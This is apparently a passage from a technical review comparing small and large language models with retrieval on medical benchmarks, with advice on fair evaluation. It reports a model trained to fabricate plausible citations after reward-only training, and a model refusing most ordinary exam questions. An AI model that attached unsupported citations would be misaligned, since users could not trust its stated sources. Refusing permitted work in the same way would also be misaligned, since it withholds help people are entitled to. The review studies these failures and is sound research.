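Wind and colleagues built radiology Retrieval and Reasoning (RaR), a system that searches Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed online reference. One of their test questions describes a patient with a mass in the left atrium of the heart and offers four diagnoses, including a blood clot and three types of tumor. RaR handles such a question in four steps:

1. Mistral Large (123B, 2024) reduces the question to a short list of clinical keywords.
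2. GPT-4o-mini (2024) plans the research and runs a separate search for each answer option. The first query contains only the diagnosis, and later queries add findings from the case. If the results are poor, the system rewords the query and gives up after four attempts.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a report with a section on each option. Each section gives evidence for and against the diagnosis and links to the source pages, and the report's conclusion stays neutral.
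4. The model under test receives the question and the report, and chooses an option.

The researchers tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice questions, giving every model the same reports. They also ran each model closed-book and with a single-pass search, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo picked up to five keywords and the system supplied the three closest passages. Mean accuracy was 67% closed-book, 69% with single-pass search and 75% with RaR. The single-pass figure may be slightly low, because only that prompt invited models to say they didn't know.

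The five sizes of Qwen 2.5 show how the gain depends on the number of parameters.

| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | Closed-book | Single-pass search | RaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 37% | 46% | 42% |
| 3B | 54% | 53% | 65% |
| 7B | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| 14B | 68% | 67% | 72% |
| 70B | 70% | 73% | 78% |

For the 7B model compared with the 70B model, claims (a) and (b) hold and claim (c) fails. Claim (b) holds only narrowly, since the 7B model answered 74 questions correctly with the reports and the 70B model answered 73 closed-book, which is a gap closure of 107%. The 70B model's lead was 15 points closed-book, 14 with the single-pass search and 7 with RaR, so the multi-step search halved the lead, while the single-pass search barely changed it.

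The 3B and 7B models gained the most. The 0.5B model did worse with the long reports than with three short passages, probably because it could not follow an argument that weighs four diagnoses. The largest models tested had less to gain. GPT-5 (2025), for example, rose from 82% to 88%.

### Where the larger model's lead comes from

A radiologist judged 48 of the 104 reports (46%) relevant, rejecting any that contained incorrect or off-topic material. On the 48 questions with relevant reports, the reports raised the mean accuracy of the 25 models from 68% to 81%. The overall averages imply a rise of only about 4 points, from 66% to 70%, on the other 56 questions.

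The published error counts also show how each model did on the two groups of questions.

| Model with RaR reports | Correct, relevant report (48 questions) | Correct, other reports (56 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 36 (75%) | 38 (68%) |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 42 (88%) | 37 (66%) |
| Qwen 2.5 70B (2024) | 43 (90%) | 38 (68%) |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 45 (94%) | 47 (84%) |

Qwen 2.5 70B's seven-question lead over the 7B version came entirely from the questions with relevant reports. Better search would probably widen that gap, because the larger model uses good evidence more reliably. Qwen3 8B, a newer model that reasons before answering, scored almost as well as the 70B model on the questions with relevant reports. GPT-5 led Qwen3 8B by only three questions when the report was relevant and by ten when it was not, so its advantage came mostly from knowledge it already had. The two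 groups contain only 48 and 56 questions, so differences of two or three answers mean little.

The organized reports also distracted the models less than the raw textbook passages did in the MedQA test. With the reports, Qwen 2.5 7B corrected 24 of its wrong answers and got 7 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. With the textbook passages, Qwen 3.5 4B had gained and lost almost equal numbers of correct answers.

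The second test consisted of 65 board-exam questions from the Technical University of Munich, none of them available in online case collections. Mean accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. The researchers grouped the models by size and medical training, and only the group of small models gained significantly. The search found relevant evidence for 74% of these questions, perhaps because exam questions use more standard wording.

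### The helper models' share of the gain

The small model did none of the searching in RaR. A 123B model chose the keywords, and GPT-4o-mini ran the searches and weighed the evidence for each diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that RaR tests how models use structured evidence, not whether they can do multi-step reasoning themselves.

The reports are clearly useful, since the same radiologist answered 51% of the 104 questions correctly without them and 68% with them. But the researchers did not test GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the reports, on the questions, so we don't know whether Qwen 2.5 7B with the reports did better than GPT-4o-mini. A fairer test of whether retrieval can replace model size would have the 7B model run the searches and write the reports itself. Bielik 11B did this kind of work for itself on the Polish procurement exam and gained about as much as GPT-4.1 did.

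The extra steps raised Qwen 2.5 7B's time per question from 3.4 seconds closed-book to 123 seconds with RaR, about 100 of which went into preparing the report. A hospital that wants a local model for confidentiality would also have to replace GPT-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

RaR also relies on the answer options, since it runs one search for each. A doctor with a real case would first have to list the possible diagnoses, or have a model do so.

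### Medical training or retrieval at 4B

An institution limited to a small model can also choose one already trained in its field. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared this option with retrieval at equal model size. It tested Gemma 3 4B, a general model, and MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of it (both 2025), on MedQA. Each model answered the questions with and without three passages from the answer explanations in MedMCQA, the set of Indian entrance exam questions.

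Wind and colleagues tested the same two models, which allows a comparison between a simple search and an elaborate one.

| Model | MedQA: closed-book | MedQA: three passages | Radiology: closed-book | Radiology: single-pass search | Radiology: RaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | 46% | 53% | 62% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | 56% | 52% | 66% |

On MedQA, medical training added 6.8 points, a statistically significant gain, while retrieval made no significant difference to either model. Buskila concludes that at this size, knowledge in the parameters counts for more than knowledge in the prompt. But that conclusion depends on how well the search worked. Buskila reports that 96% of searches returned at least one passage that passed a similarity threshold, but not how many returned the fact the question needed. Explanations written for one country's exam may not cover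 the facts tested in another's.

In radiology, the general model with RaR reports scored 6 points higher than the medical model did closed-book, and the medical model with reports scored higher still. The gains from medical training and good retrieval therefore seem to add up, although the helper models contributed to the radiology scores. However, a simple search lowered MedGemma's score in both tests. Similarly, retrieval helped the fine-tuned model less than the original in the reactor study.

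### Retrieving only when it helps

Retrieval changed many more answers in Buskila's test than the totals suggest. It corrected 156 of Gemma's answers and spoiled 145, while for MedGemma it corrected 124 and spoiled 148. If a system used the passages only on questions where they helped, Gemma would score 58.7% and MedGemma 63.0%, gains of about 12 and 10 points. No real system could reach these figures, because it would have to know in advance which of two answers was right, and some of the corrected answers were lucky guesses. The figures do show how much accuracy the models lose when passages distract them.

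Selective retrieval tries to recover part of this loss by deciding for each question whether to search or to use the results. Alkiek and colleagues suggest searching only when a model lacks confidence or gives different answers on repeated attempts, but they did not test this. Wind and colleagues suggest running the slow multi-step search only when the model is uncertain. But a small model's confidence is an imperfect guide, since many of the questions it misses are ones it gets wrong on every attempt.

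Self-RAG (2024) trains the model to produce special markers that indicate when to search and whether a passage is useful. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compared Self-RAG with MedRAG, using the same 7B model and documents for both. Self-RAG averaged 67.3% on four medical tests, about one point more than MedRAG, so deciding when to search evidently added little by itself.

### Training on questions paired with passages

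*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* reported that small models without further training often fail to use a passage that contains the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers does not necessarily fix this, because its training prompts contain no passages. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning adds them.

An early version, *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024), trained Llama 2 7B (2023) on questions that each came with several documents. For some questions, one document contained the answer and the rest were distractors. For others, all the documents were distractors, so the model had to memorize the answer. GPT-4 wrote the training answers, which included step-by-step reasoning and quotations from the relevant document.

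Training without documents can make a model worse at using them. On a test of writing code from software documentation, Llama 2 scored 61.1% without documents after ordinary fine-tuning, but 42.6% with them. RAFT scored 74.0% on the same test. On PubMedQA, RAFT scored 73.3%, compared with 71.6% for GPT-3.5 with retrieval, but on HotpotQA it scored 35.3%, compared with 41.5% for GPT-3.5. Some of RAFT's gain comes from learning the expected form of an answer. Before training, Llama 2 scored 0.03% on HotpotQA with documents, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to its style of answering.

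Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, explain in terms of the training loss why passages in the prompt might change what a model learns. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer, and training reduces it. Suppose the answer to a question x consists of a statement of facts k followed by reasoning r. Without passages, the loss is

−log p(k | x) − log p(r | x, k)

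With retrieved passages R in the prompt, it becomes

−log p(k | x, R) − log p(r | x, R, k)

In an invented example, the model gives the facts a probability of 1% without the passages and 50% with them, and gives the reasoning 20% in both cases. The loss, in natural logarithms, is 4.6 + 1.6 without passages and 0.7 + 1.6 with them. The reasoning accounts for 26% of the loss without passages and 70% with them, so training with passages puts more weight on reasoning and less on memorizing facts.

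Wang and colleagues generated training answers with QwQ-32B (2024), an open-weight reasoning model, giving it up to eight attempts at each question. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B (2024) with DeepSeek R1, both using the same search. Besides MedQA, PubMedQA and BioASQ, the tests cover court decisions (CaseHOLD) and fact-checking in public health (PubHealth), Covid-19 (CoVERT) and finance (FinFact).

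| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: closed-book | With passages | Trained, with passages | DeepSeek R1: closed-book | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 61.4% | 73.5% | 84.1% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| PubMedQA | 52.0% | 72.4% | 75.8% | 53.2% | 75.4% |
| BioASQ | 77.1% | 86.7% | 93.7% | 87.7% | 93.9% |
| PubHealth | 33.7% | 50.7% | 66.4% | 49.7% | 61.3% |
| CoVERT | 51.7% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
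| CaseHOLD | 22.9% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 20.6% | 74.1% |
| FinFact | 34.3% | 53.0% | 64.1% | 49.2% | 61.3% |

After training, the 8B model matched or beat DeepSeek R1 on four of the seven tests when both had the same passages, and came within about a point on two more. Claim (c) holds or nearly holds on these six. On MedQA, the only licensing exam, DeepSeek R1 with the passages still led by 8.7 points. Plain retrieval closed 38% of the 8B model's gap to DeepSeek R1's closed-book score on that exam, and retrieval with training closed 71%.

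The comparison favors the small model because only that model was fine-tuned for these tests. Fine-tuning without retrieved passages raised its score from 33.7% to 56.1% on PubHealth and from 34.3% to 56.5% on FinFact, but only from 61.4% to 65.1% on MedQA. Much of the gain on the two fact-checking tests, PubHealth and FinFact, probably came from learning how they use labels such as "true" and "unproven".

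Including the passages during training also made little difference on MedQA. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama without passages and supplied them only at test time, it scored 83.0%, one point below the full method. That baseline was unstable, with scores between 74% and 83%, and the paper reports the best one.

### Teaching a model to search

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to search without examples from a teacher. The model generates text until it produces a search query. The software pauses it, inserts the retrieved passages, and lets it continue until it answers or searches again. A script scores the final answer, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Search-R1 (2025), a widely used version of this method, gives a score of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

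Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tried the method on Qwen 3.5 0.8B (2026), which is far smaller than the models in most earlier work. The model attempts each question five times, and each attempt has an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = (score − mean score of the five) / standard deviation of the five

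A very small model often misses on every attempt, and if all five attempts score 0, there is no difference to learn from. Partial credit for overlapping words helps. Suppose the reference answer is "Andrew Lloyd Webber", one attempt gives "Lloyd Webber" and the other four are entirely wrong. Under exact matching, all five score 0. With partial credit, "Lloyd Webber" scores 0.8 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.32, so the advantage is 2.0 for the near miss and −0.5 for each of the others.

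Exact-match scoring gave the worst results in all three repetitions, even when the researchers measured success by exact matches. The best run raised average accuracy on seven sets of general-knowledge questions from 9.2% to 35.2%. The true gain may be slightly smaller because the researchers picked the best version by its score on the same test questions.

This kind of training seems to teach searching rather than facts. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B scored 53.5% on MedQA closed-book before such training and 52.5% after. A gain that appears only when the model can search comes much closer to replacing model size with retrieved knowledge than a gain that also appears closed-book.

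Chen and colleagues ran several of these methods on Qwen 2.5 7B with the same documents, which included clinical guidelines, drug information and PubMed abstracts. The table gives the average accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical subjects of MMLU.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 59.4% |
| Repeated search with refined queries, no training (i-MedRAG) | 68.2% |
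| Fine-tuning on a larger model's searches | 69.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with exact-match scoring (Search-R1) | 72.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 74.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning that also checks citations | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) with the same repeated search, no training | 84.3% |

Repeated search without training produced more than half of the total gain. Search-R1, which does not need examples from a teacher model, added most of the rest. The trained 7B model still scored 9 points below GPT-4o when both had the same documents, so claim (c) fails.

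Checking citations addresses a problem that accuracy scores don't show. After fine-tuning, 16.5% of the claims in the model's explanations lacked a citation or cited a document that did not support them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points but also raised this share to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to answer from memory and attach plausible-looking citations. A higher score after search training therefore doesn't prove that the model is using the documents.

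Their remedy changes the reward. In slightly simplified form, it is

reward = correct × gate + λ₂ · relevance + λ₃ · support − λ₄ · searches

The terms have the following meanings:

- "Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The gate is 1 only if every claim in the explanation has enough support from the documents it cites. A right answer with an unsupported explanation earns no credit for accuracy.
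- "Relevance" is the share of searches that returned relevant text.
- "Support" measures how well the cited documents back the claims, and becomes a penalty if any claim fails.
- "Searches" is the number of searches as a share of the maximum allowed, which discourages needless ones.
- λ₂, λ₃ and λ₄ set the weight of each term.

With this reward, the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

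### ATHENA-R1: an 8B model trained to consult drug databases

The clearest case for claim (c) comes from a model trained extensively for one task. Gao, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe*, trained Qwen3 8B to use 212 tools that query official drug labels and biomedical databases. The tools return facts such as a drug's approved uses, interactions and risks in pregnancy. The resulting model, ATHENA-R1, calls several tools in turn, using each result to select the next lookup.

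Its training had two stages. First, cooperating AI agents wrote practice questions and worked solutions that included 281,695 tool calls, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. *TxAgent* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, explains that one set of agents wrote the questions from verified drug and disease information, and another wrote the reasoning and called the tools. In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering correctly, gathering evidence and not repeating steps.

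The main test has 456 treatment questions. In each, several drugs suit the disease, but a detail of the patient's case, such as pregnancy or another medication, rules some of them out. The models wrote free-form answers, and GPT-5 matched each answer to one of the options.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no tools | 39.2% |
| ATHENA-R1 (8B) with tools | 82.9% |
| GPT-5, no tools | 72.2% |
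| GPT-5, tools optional | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, tools required on every question | 70.2% |

All three claims hold here, and the 8B model beat GPT-5 by 12.7 points when both had to use the tools. When ATHENA-R1 matched its own answers to the options, it scored 74.8%, still above every GPT-5 result. By that measure, fine-tuning raised the untrained model's score from 39.2% to 66.5%, and reinforcement learning added another 8.3 points. ATHENA-R1 scored 8.1 points higher when GPT-5 did the matching, which may be because GPT-5 read unclear answers more accurately or because its own knowledge influenced the match.

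When GPT-5 could choose whether to use the tools, it used them on only 1% of questions, yet its score fell by 5.3 points. The tools can hardly have caused that drop, so the new prompt or chance must have lowered the score. Differences of about this size between conditions are therefore weak evidence that the tools help or hurt. ATHENA-R1 led GPT-5 by more than 5.3 points when GPT-5 was required to use the tools.

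Its advantage depends on a close match between the task, the tools and the training. The test questions came from the same official drug labels that the tools search, and only the 8B model had been trained to use these tools. ToolACE-8B, another 8B model with general training in tool use, had the same 212 tools and scored 13.4%. Gao and colleagues suggest that targeted training may be more effective than scale for tasks of this kind, but they did not test this directly by training a larger model the same way.

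### Where a larger model's knowledge enters

In RaR, larger models help while the small model is answering a question. They can also help in advance by writing the text that the small model will search, as GPT-5 did with its notes for the MedQA test. In *Evolve* (2026), a larger model compiles source material into coherent sections, and small models scored 5 to 9 points higher with these sections than with ordinary passages. The system stores the sections for reuse, so it needed 57% fewer calls to the larger model once the store was full. *Evolve* describes its method as adding knowledge rather than intelligence, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points on MMLU, a test that draws more on what a model already knows.

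Text written by a strong model for practice questions might give away the answers to similar test questions. Alkiek and colleagues checked for this by giving the small models the notes and the answer options but not the question. The models chose the right option 38.4% of the time, compared with 39.8% with textbook passages instead of notes and 22.7% with only the options. The notes therefore gave away no more than a textbook would. Five random notes lowered accuracy by 2 points, so the gain came from the match between note and question. In law, the right notes added only 3.3 points and closed 9% of the gap to GPT-5.

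Notes have a practical advantage over training because an institution can read and correct them, and the same notes work for any small model without training it. But they contain GPT-5's judgment about which facts matter and which mistakes to avoid, so any improvement in the small model comes partly from GPT-5's parameters, even though GPT-5 never sees the test question.

Training data can pass on a larger model's knowledge to a small one in the same way. GPT-4 wrote the answers for RAFT, QwQ-32B wrote those for RARE, and a stronger model supplied the example searches for MedAgent-R1. These answers contain both facts and a way of reasoning, and fine-tuning stores some of each in the small model's parameters. Llama 3.1 8B's small closed-book gain on MedQA suggests ordinary fine-tuning taught it few medical facts. The teacher's way of reasoning through a case probably mattered more, since the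 trained 8B model scored within 2 points of QwQ-32B's closed-book result.

An institution can get good value from this arrangement because it pays for the large model once and then runs only the small one. If the documents are confidential, the teacher must also run on the institution's own machines. QwQ-32B would need about 64 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, which one large workstation can provide.

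Even a small model used without further training may already have learned from a larger model's output, a process called distillation. Jayadas and colleagues avoid calling Qwen 3.5 0.8B "distilled" because no primary source documents how Alibaba produced its small models.

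## How to run a fair comparison between small and large models

The tests described so far differ in their models, documents, prompts and scoring, and many leave out a run that their conclusion depends on. A fair comparison starts by running the small and the large model on the same questions, each closed-book and with retrieval. These four runs give S0, SR, L0 and LR. Researchers most often leave out LR, which claim (c) depends on.

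The four scores also show whether retrieval narrows the gap between the models:

change in the gap = (SR − S0) − (LR − L0)

With the invented scores used earlier, this is 22 − 14, or 8 points.

Each further control prevents a particular error:

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Choose both models from one family and generation | Mistaking newer training for greater size |
| Use the same corpus, passages and prompt | Mistaking better search queries or clearer instructions for better reading |
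| Use the same numerical precision and the same limit on reasoning | Mistaking compression or a shorter answer for missing knowledge |
| Count refusals and unreadable replies | Mistaking a repaired answer format for retrieved knowledge |
| Add a run with oracle passages | Blaming the model for a failed search |
| Add a run with irrelevant passages | Crediting the documents with an effect of any added text |
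| Tune the system on separate questions | Reporting a lucky set-up as an improvement |
| Name every helper model and test it too | Crediting the small model with a larger model's work |

### Separating size from generation, reasoning and precision

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions without retrieval. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for US board exams. The main comparison pairs a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers.

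| Smaller model | Larger model | Larger model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (2025) | GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284B (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6T (2026) | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (2026) | Qwen 3.7 Plus (2026) | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B (2025) | 18.7 |
| Ministral 8B (2025) | Mistral Large 3, 675B (2025) | 10.4 |
| MedGemma 4B (2025) | MedGemma 27B (2025) | 6.6 |

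The smaller models trail by 8.7 points on average. Two of them have more than 10B parameters, and one of those has 284B. In the other four pairs, the smaller models trail by an average of 10.3 points.

Meta's pair has the widest gap, but it also spans two model generations. The effect of generation can be very large. On MedQA, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9%, 24.4 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B (67.5%), though the two are almost the same size. A study that compares Llama 3.1 8B with a large model from 2026 would wrongly attribute much of the effect of generation to size.

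A report should also give each model's total and active parameter counts, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen 3.5 35B uses about 3B per token, fewer than the 9B version.

Letting only one model reason before answering also distorts the comparison. Qwen 3.5 35B led the 9B version by 4.3 points with reasoning switched off for both, but by only 1.4 points when the 9B model alone reasoned.

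Compressing a model's parameters to 4 bits changes many answers even when the total score barely changes. Amogh Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compressed Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) with two common methods, and the two versions scored 74.3% and 73.7% on 1,000 math word problems. But between the first version and the second, 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong and 8.5% went from wrong to right. If an experimenter runs the closed-book and retrieval tests at different precisions, changes like these mix with the effect of the documents.

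### Replies that the scoring script cannot use

*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the Swedish exam for doctors. It scored 6.36% on questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%. The model refused to answer 74% of the questions and told the user to see a medical professional instead. The scoring rule also rejected any reply that left out the option's label, such as "a)".

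If the retrieved passages had only made the model stop refusing to answer, its score could have risen steeply even if the facts in them didn't help. The cardiology test had a similar problem, because Llama 3.1 8B favored option A until it was given documents.

The rule that extracts the answer from a model's reply also affects the score. Singh changed only this rule when scoring one model's replies to a set of mathematical problems, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

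A fair report gives the share of replies in each run that are refusals, are unreadable, or choose each option letter, and it uses the same rule to extract answers from every run. If S0 is close to the guessing rate, the experimenter should fix the prompt before measuring any gain. Another run, with the retrieval prompt but no passages, shows how much of the gain comes from the prompt's wording.

### Oracle passages, irrelevant passages and tuning

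In the retrieval run, both models can receive the same stored passages, or each can search with its own queries. Separate searches work for comparing complete systems, but only shared passages isolate how well the models use evidence.

Oracle passages should come from the corpus that the search covers, and a person should confirm that each one contains the needed fact.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* claims that added text makes small models miss questions they would otherwise answer correctly, whatever the text's quality. One way to test this is to give the model irrelevant passages, which the search returned for a different question, with the same total length as the ordinary passages. If accuracy falls as much as it does with ordinary passages, the added text is enough to explain the loss. If accuracy rises above the closed-book score, the prompt has probably fixed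 a formatting problem.

The experimenter should also choose the search method, number of passages and prompt using questions that do not count toward the result. For the Polish procurement exam, Karp and colleagues chose their advanced system using past exams. They could submit only one set of answers per model on the live exam, where the system's gains were smaller. The gains may have shrunk partly because the difficulty of the questions had changed, as the examiners told the researchers.

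A helper model needs to be tested on its own. If it scores as high as the small model does with the helper's reports, the small model may have added nothing. The radiology test with RaR did not include such a run for GPT-4o-mini, its helper model.

### Test questions in the training data

Medical test sets are public, and many websites copy them, so a model may have seen the questions in training. This is called contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of it by giving each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) then judged whether each model's question matched the original.

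The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B about a tenth. Every model scored higher on the questions it could reconstruct than on the rest. The table shows how much this advantage could have added to the scores on the 2,576 questions from the three sets with medical answer options, which exclude PubMedQA. The last column is the share of reconstructed questions multiplied by the difference in accuracy.

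| Model | Questions reconstructed | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest | Possible addition to the score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 13.8% | 88.7% | 82.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.3% | 88.7% | 83.7% | 0.9 |

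The larger models reconstructed more questions, but GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B gained more on the questions they could reconstruct. The possible benefit is therefore greater for the small model in two of the three pairs and for the large model in the third. This benefit is less than 2 points, which is too small to explain most of the gaps.

Even these figures probably overstate the effect of memory, because easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. In a sample of 120 successful reconstructions, reviewing models found none with a distinctive detail that could only have come from memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave the models the first half of a question and asked for the rest, and telling a model which test the question came from did not bring its text any closer to the original. These checks make word-for-word memorization unlikely, but a model can benefit from having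 seen a question even if it can't recite it.

Stronger contamination could distort a comparison in either direction. In a hypothetical case, one model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions and still gives them when retrieval is added.

| Invented case | S0 | SR | L0 | LR | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 50% | 72% | 70% | 84% | 110% |
| Large model has memorized a fifth | 50% | 72% | 76% | 87.2% | 85% |
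| Small model has memorized a fifth | 60% | 77.6% | 70% | 84% | 176% |

Claim (b) holds on the clean questions but fails on the full test because the large model is contaminated. Contamination also makes documents look less useful to the large model, which gains 11.2 points instead of 14, because documents can't improve answers it has memorized. Large models are more exposed to this problem because they retain text they have seen only a few times. A small model is at risk if its developer fine-tuned it on exam-style questions that included some of the test.

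The best way to avoid testing models on questions they saw in training is to use questions written after both models finished training, or questions that nobody has published. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend adding new questions on a fixed schedule and reporting scores separately for questions released after a model's training data ends. They also suggest rewriting any question that several models can reconstruct.

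### Documents chosen with the test in mind

The corpus can also contain text tailored to the test. Moëll and colleagues built a search store from medical text files and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) on the Swedish doctors' exam. Its score rose from 52.15% to 65.57% with retrieval. They warn readers not to rely on this gain, because they had made the benchmark, knew its question types and could add text to match. In their view, the experiment shows that suitable text can answer specific questions, not that retrieval improves medical understanding.

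The two scores also seem to cover different sets of questions. A score of 52.15% equals 279 correct answers out of 535, the whole exam, while 65.57% equals 320 out of 488, the number the researchers used in the retrieval test. The gain on those 488 questions could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 points, depending on how many of the other 47 the model answered correctly in the whole exam.

Leakage of this kind favors claim (c). When a passage almost states the answer, a small model can use it about as well as a large one, and both scores approach 100%. The exam-book explanations in the anesthesiology study came close to this.

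To prevent leakage, someone who has not seen the questions should choose the documents, and the choice should be final before testing begins. Practice-question books and answer explanations don't belong in the corpus unless the eventual users would have them too. Software can then look for long runs of words that appear in both the questions and the corpus.

### How many questions a comparison needs

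Two models that take the same test agree on most questions, and these reveal nothing about which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions only the large model answers correctly, and c is the number only the small model answers correctly. A result above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning a difference at least this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

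Suppose the models disagree on 21 of the 104 questions in the radiology test, and the large model is right on 13 of those. It leads by 5 percentage points, but χ² is only 25/21, or 1.2, which is not significant. With the same proportions on a 626-question test, the models disagree on 125 questions, and the large model is right on 78 of them and the small model on 47. χ² is then 961/125, or 7.7, and the same 5-point lead is clearly significant.

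The number of questions needed follows from two quantities, the difference δ that the test should detect and the share d of questions on which the models disagree:

n = (1.96 · √d + 0.842 · √(d − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a 5-point difference and 20% disagreement, the formula gives

n = (0.877 + 0.374)² / 0.0025 ≈ 626

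If the models disagree on 30% of the questions, the number of questions needed rises to about 940. The 20% figure is realistic for retrieval experiments. For example, adding textbook passages changed whether Qwen 3.5 4B answered correctly on about 19% of the MedQA questions.

The same quantities give the margin of error for a finished test. With 104 questions and 20% disagreement, the 95% interval around the measured difference is

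±1.96 · √(0.20 / 104) ≈ ±8.6 points

A margin of this size leaves claim (b) open in the radiology test, where it held by a single question.

Testing whether retrieval helps the small model more than the large one is even harder, because both gains are uncertain. If retrieved passages change 20% of each model's results independently, detecting a 5-point difference between the gains takes about 1,250 questions.

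Treating the two scores as coming from separate tests wastes information. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models from a public ranking and found that the paired method typically needs less than half as many questions. Still, many published rankings rest on differences that the tests are too small to detect reliably. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, has 12,032 questions, yet Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in its top ten were unreliable. The number rose to six when Kotawala adjusted for subject, because questions on the same subject are not fully independent. Follow-up questions about one patient cause the same problem, and Moëll and colleagues group them when they calculate error margins.

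### Why "not significantly different" does not mean equal

A small test can miss even a large difference between models. In the stroke-guideline study, the 13-point gap between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not statistically significant, but that does not show the two models are equally good.

To support a claim of equality, the researcher first declares an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests follow. One checks that the large model does not lead by more than the margin, and the other checks that the small model doesn't. At the 5% level, both succeed if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points, invented results would lead to these conclusions:

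| Large model's lead, 90% interval (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to +3 | Equivalent |
| +1 to +4 | The large model is better, but by too little to matter |
| −4 to +12 | Undecided, and the test needs more questions |
| +6 to +14 | The large model is better by more than the margin |

The second case occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve puzzles in Korean and in English, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 models in the equivalence test passed, although a paired test detected differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them.

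Singh gives a formula for planning such a test, where m is the margin:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · √d / m)²

With 20% disagreement and a 5-point margin, the comparison needs 495 questions to test claim (c), which requires only that the small model is not worse by more than the margin. Full equivalence also requires that it is not better by more than the margin. With 495 questions, two equally good models would pass both tests only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 685 questions, or more than 4,200 with a 2-point margin, because halving the margin quadruples the number.

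The margin should come from the intended use. A clinic that would accept three more wrong answers per hundred to keep patient data on its own machines has a margin of 3 points. Researchers must also choose the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats a margin calculated from the data afterwards as weaker evidence, which can rule out large effects but cannot establish equivalence. Researchers rarely set the margin in advance. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin beforehand.

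### Free-text answers and automated graders

Real questions seldom come with four answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from the 2,576 medical questions, the mean accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The larger model's lead grew in all six pairs, from an average of 10.1 points to 13.4. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make small models look closer to large ones than they would be in use.

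The missing options may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The models used about 2,200 tokens per question with the options and 700 without them, so they probably also reasoned less. Qwen 3.5 9B went from about 5,700 tokens to 530, and its accuracy fell by 36.8 points. Part of the wider gap comes from measuring it in percentage points, because the best multiple-choice scores are near the ceiling. When the researchers compared odds instead, the gap did not widen.

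Many studies use a language model to grade free-text answers, which works well when the answers are short and have a clear reference answer. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the medical answers, and a veterinarian who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

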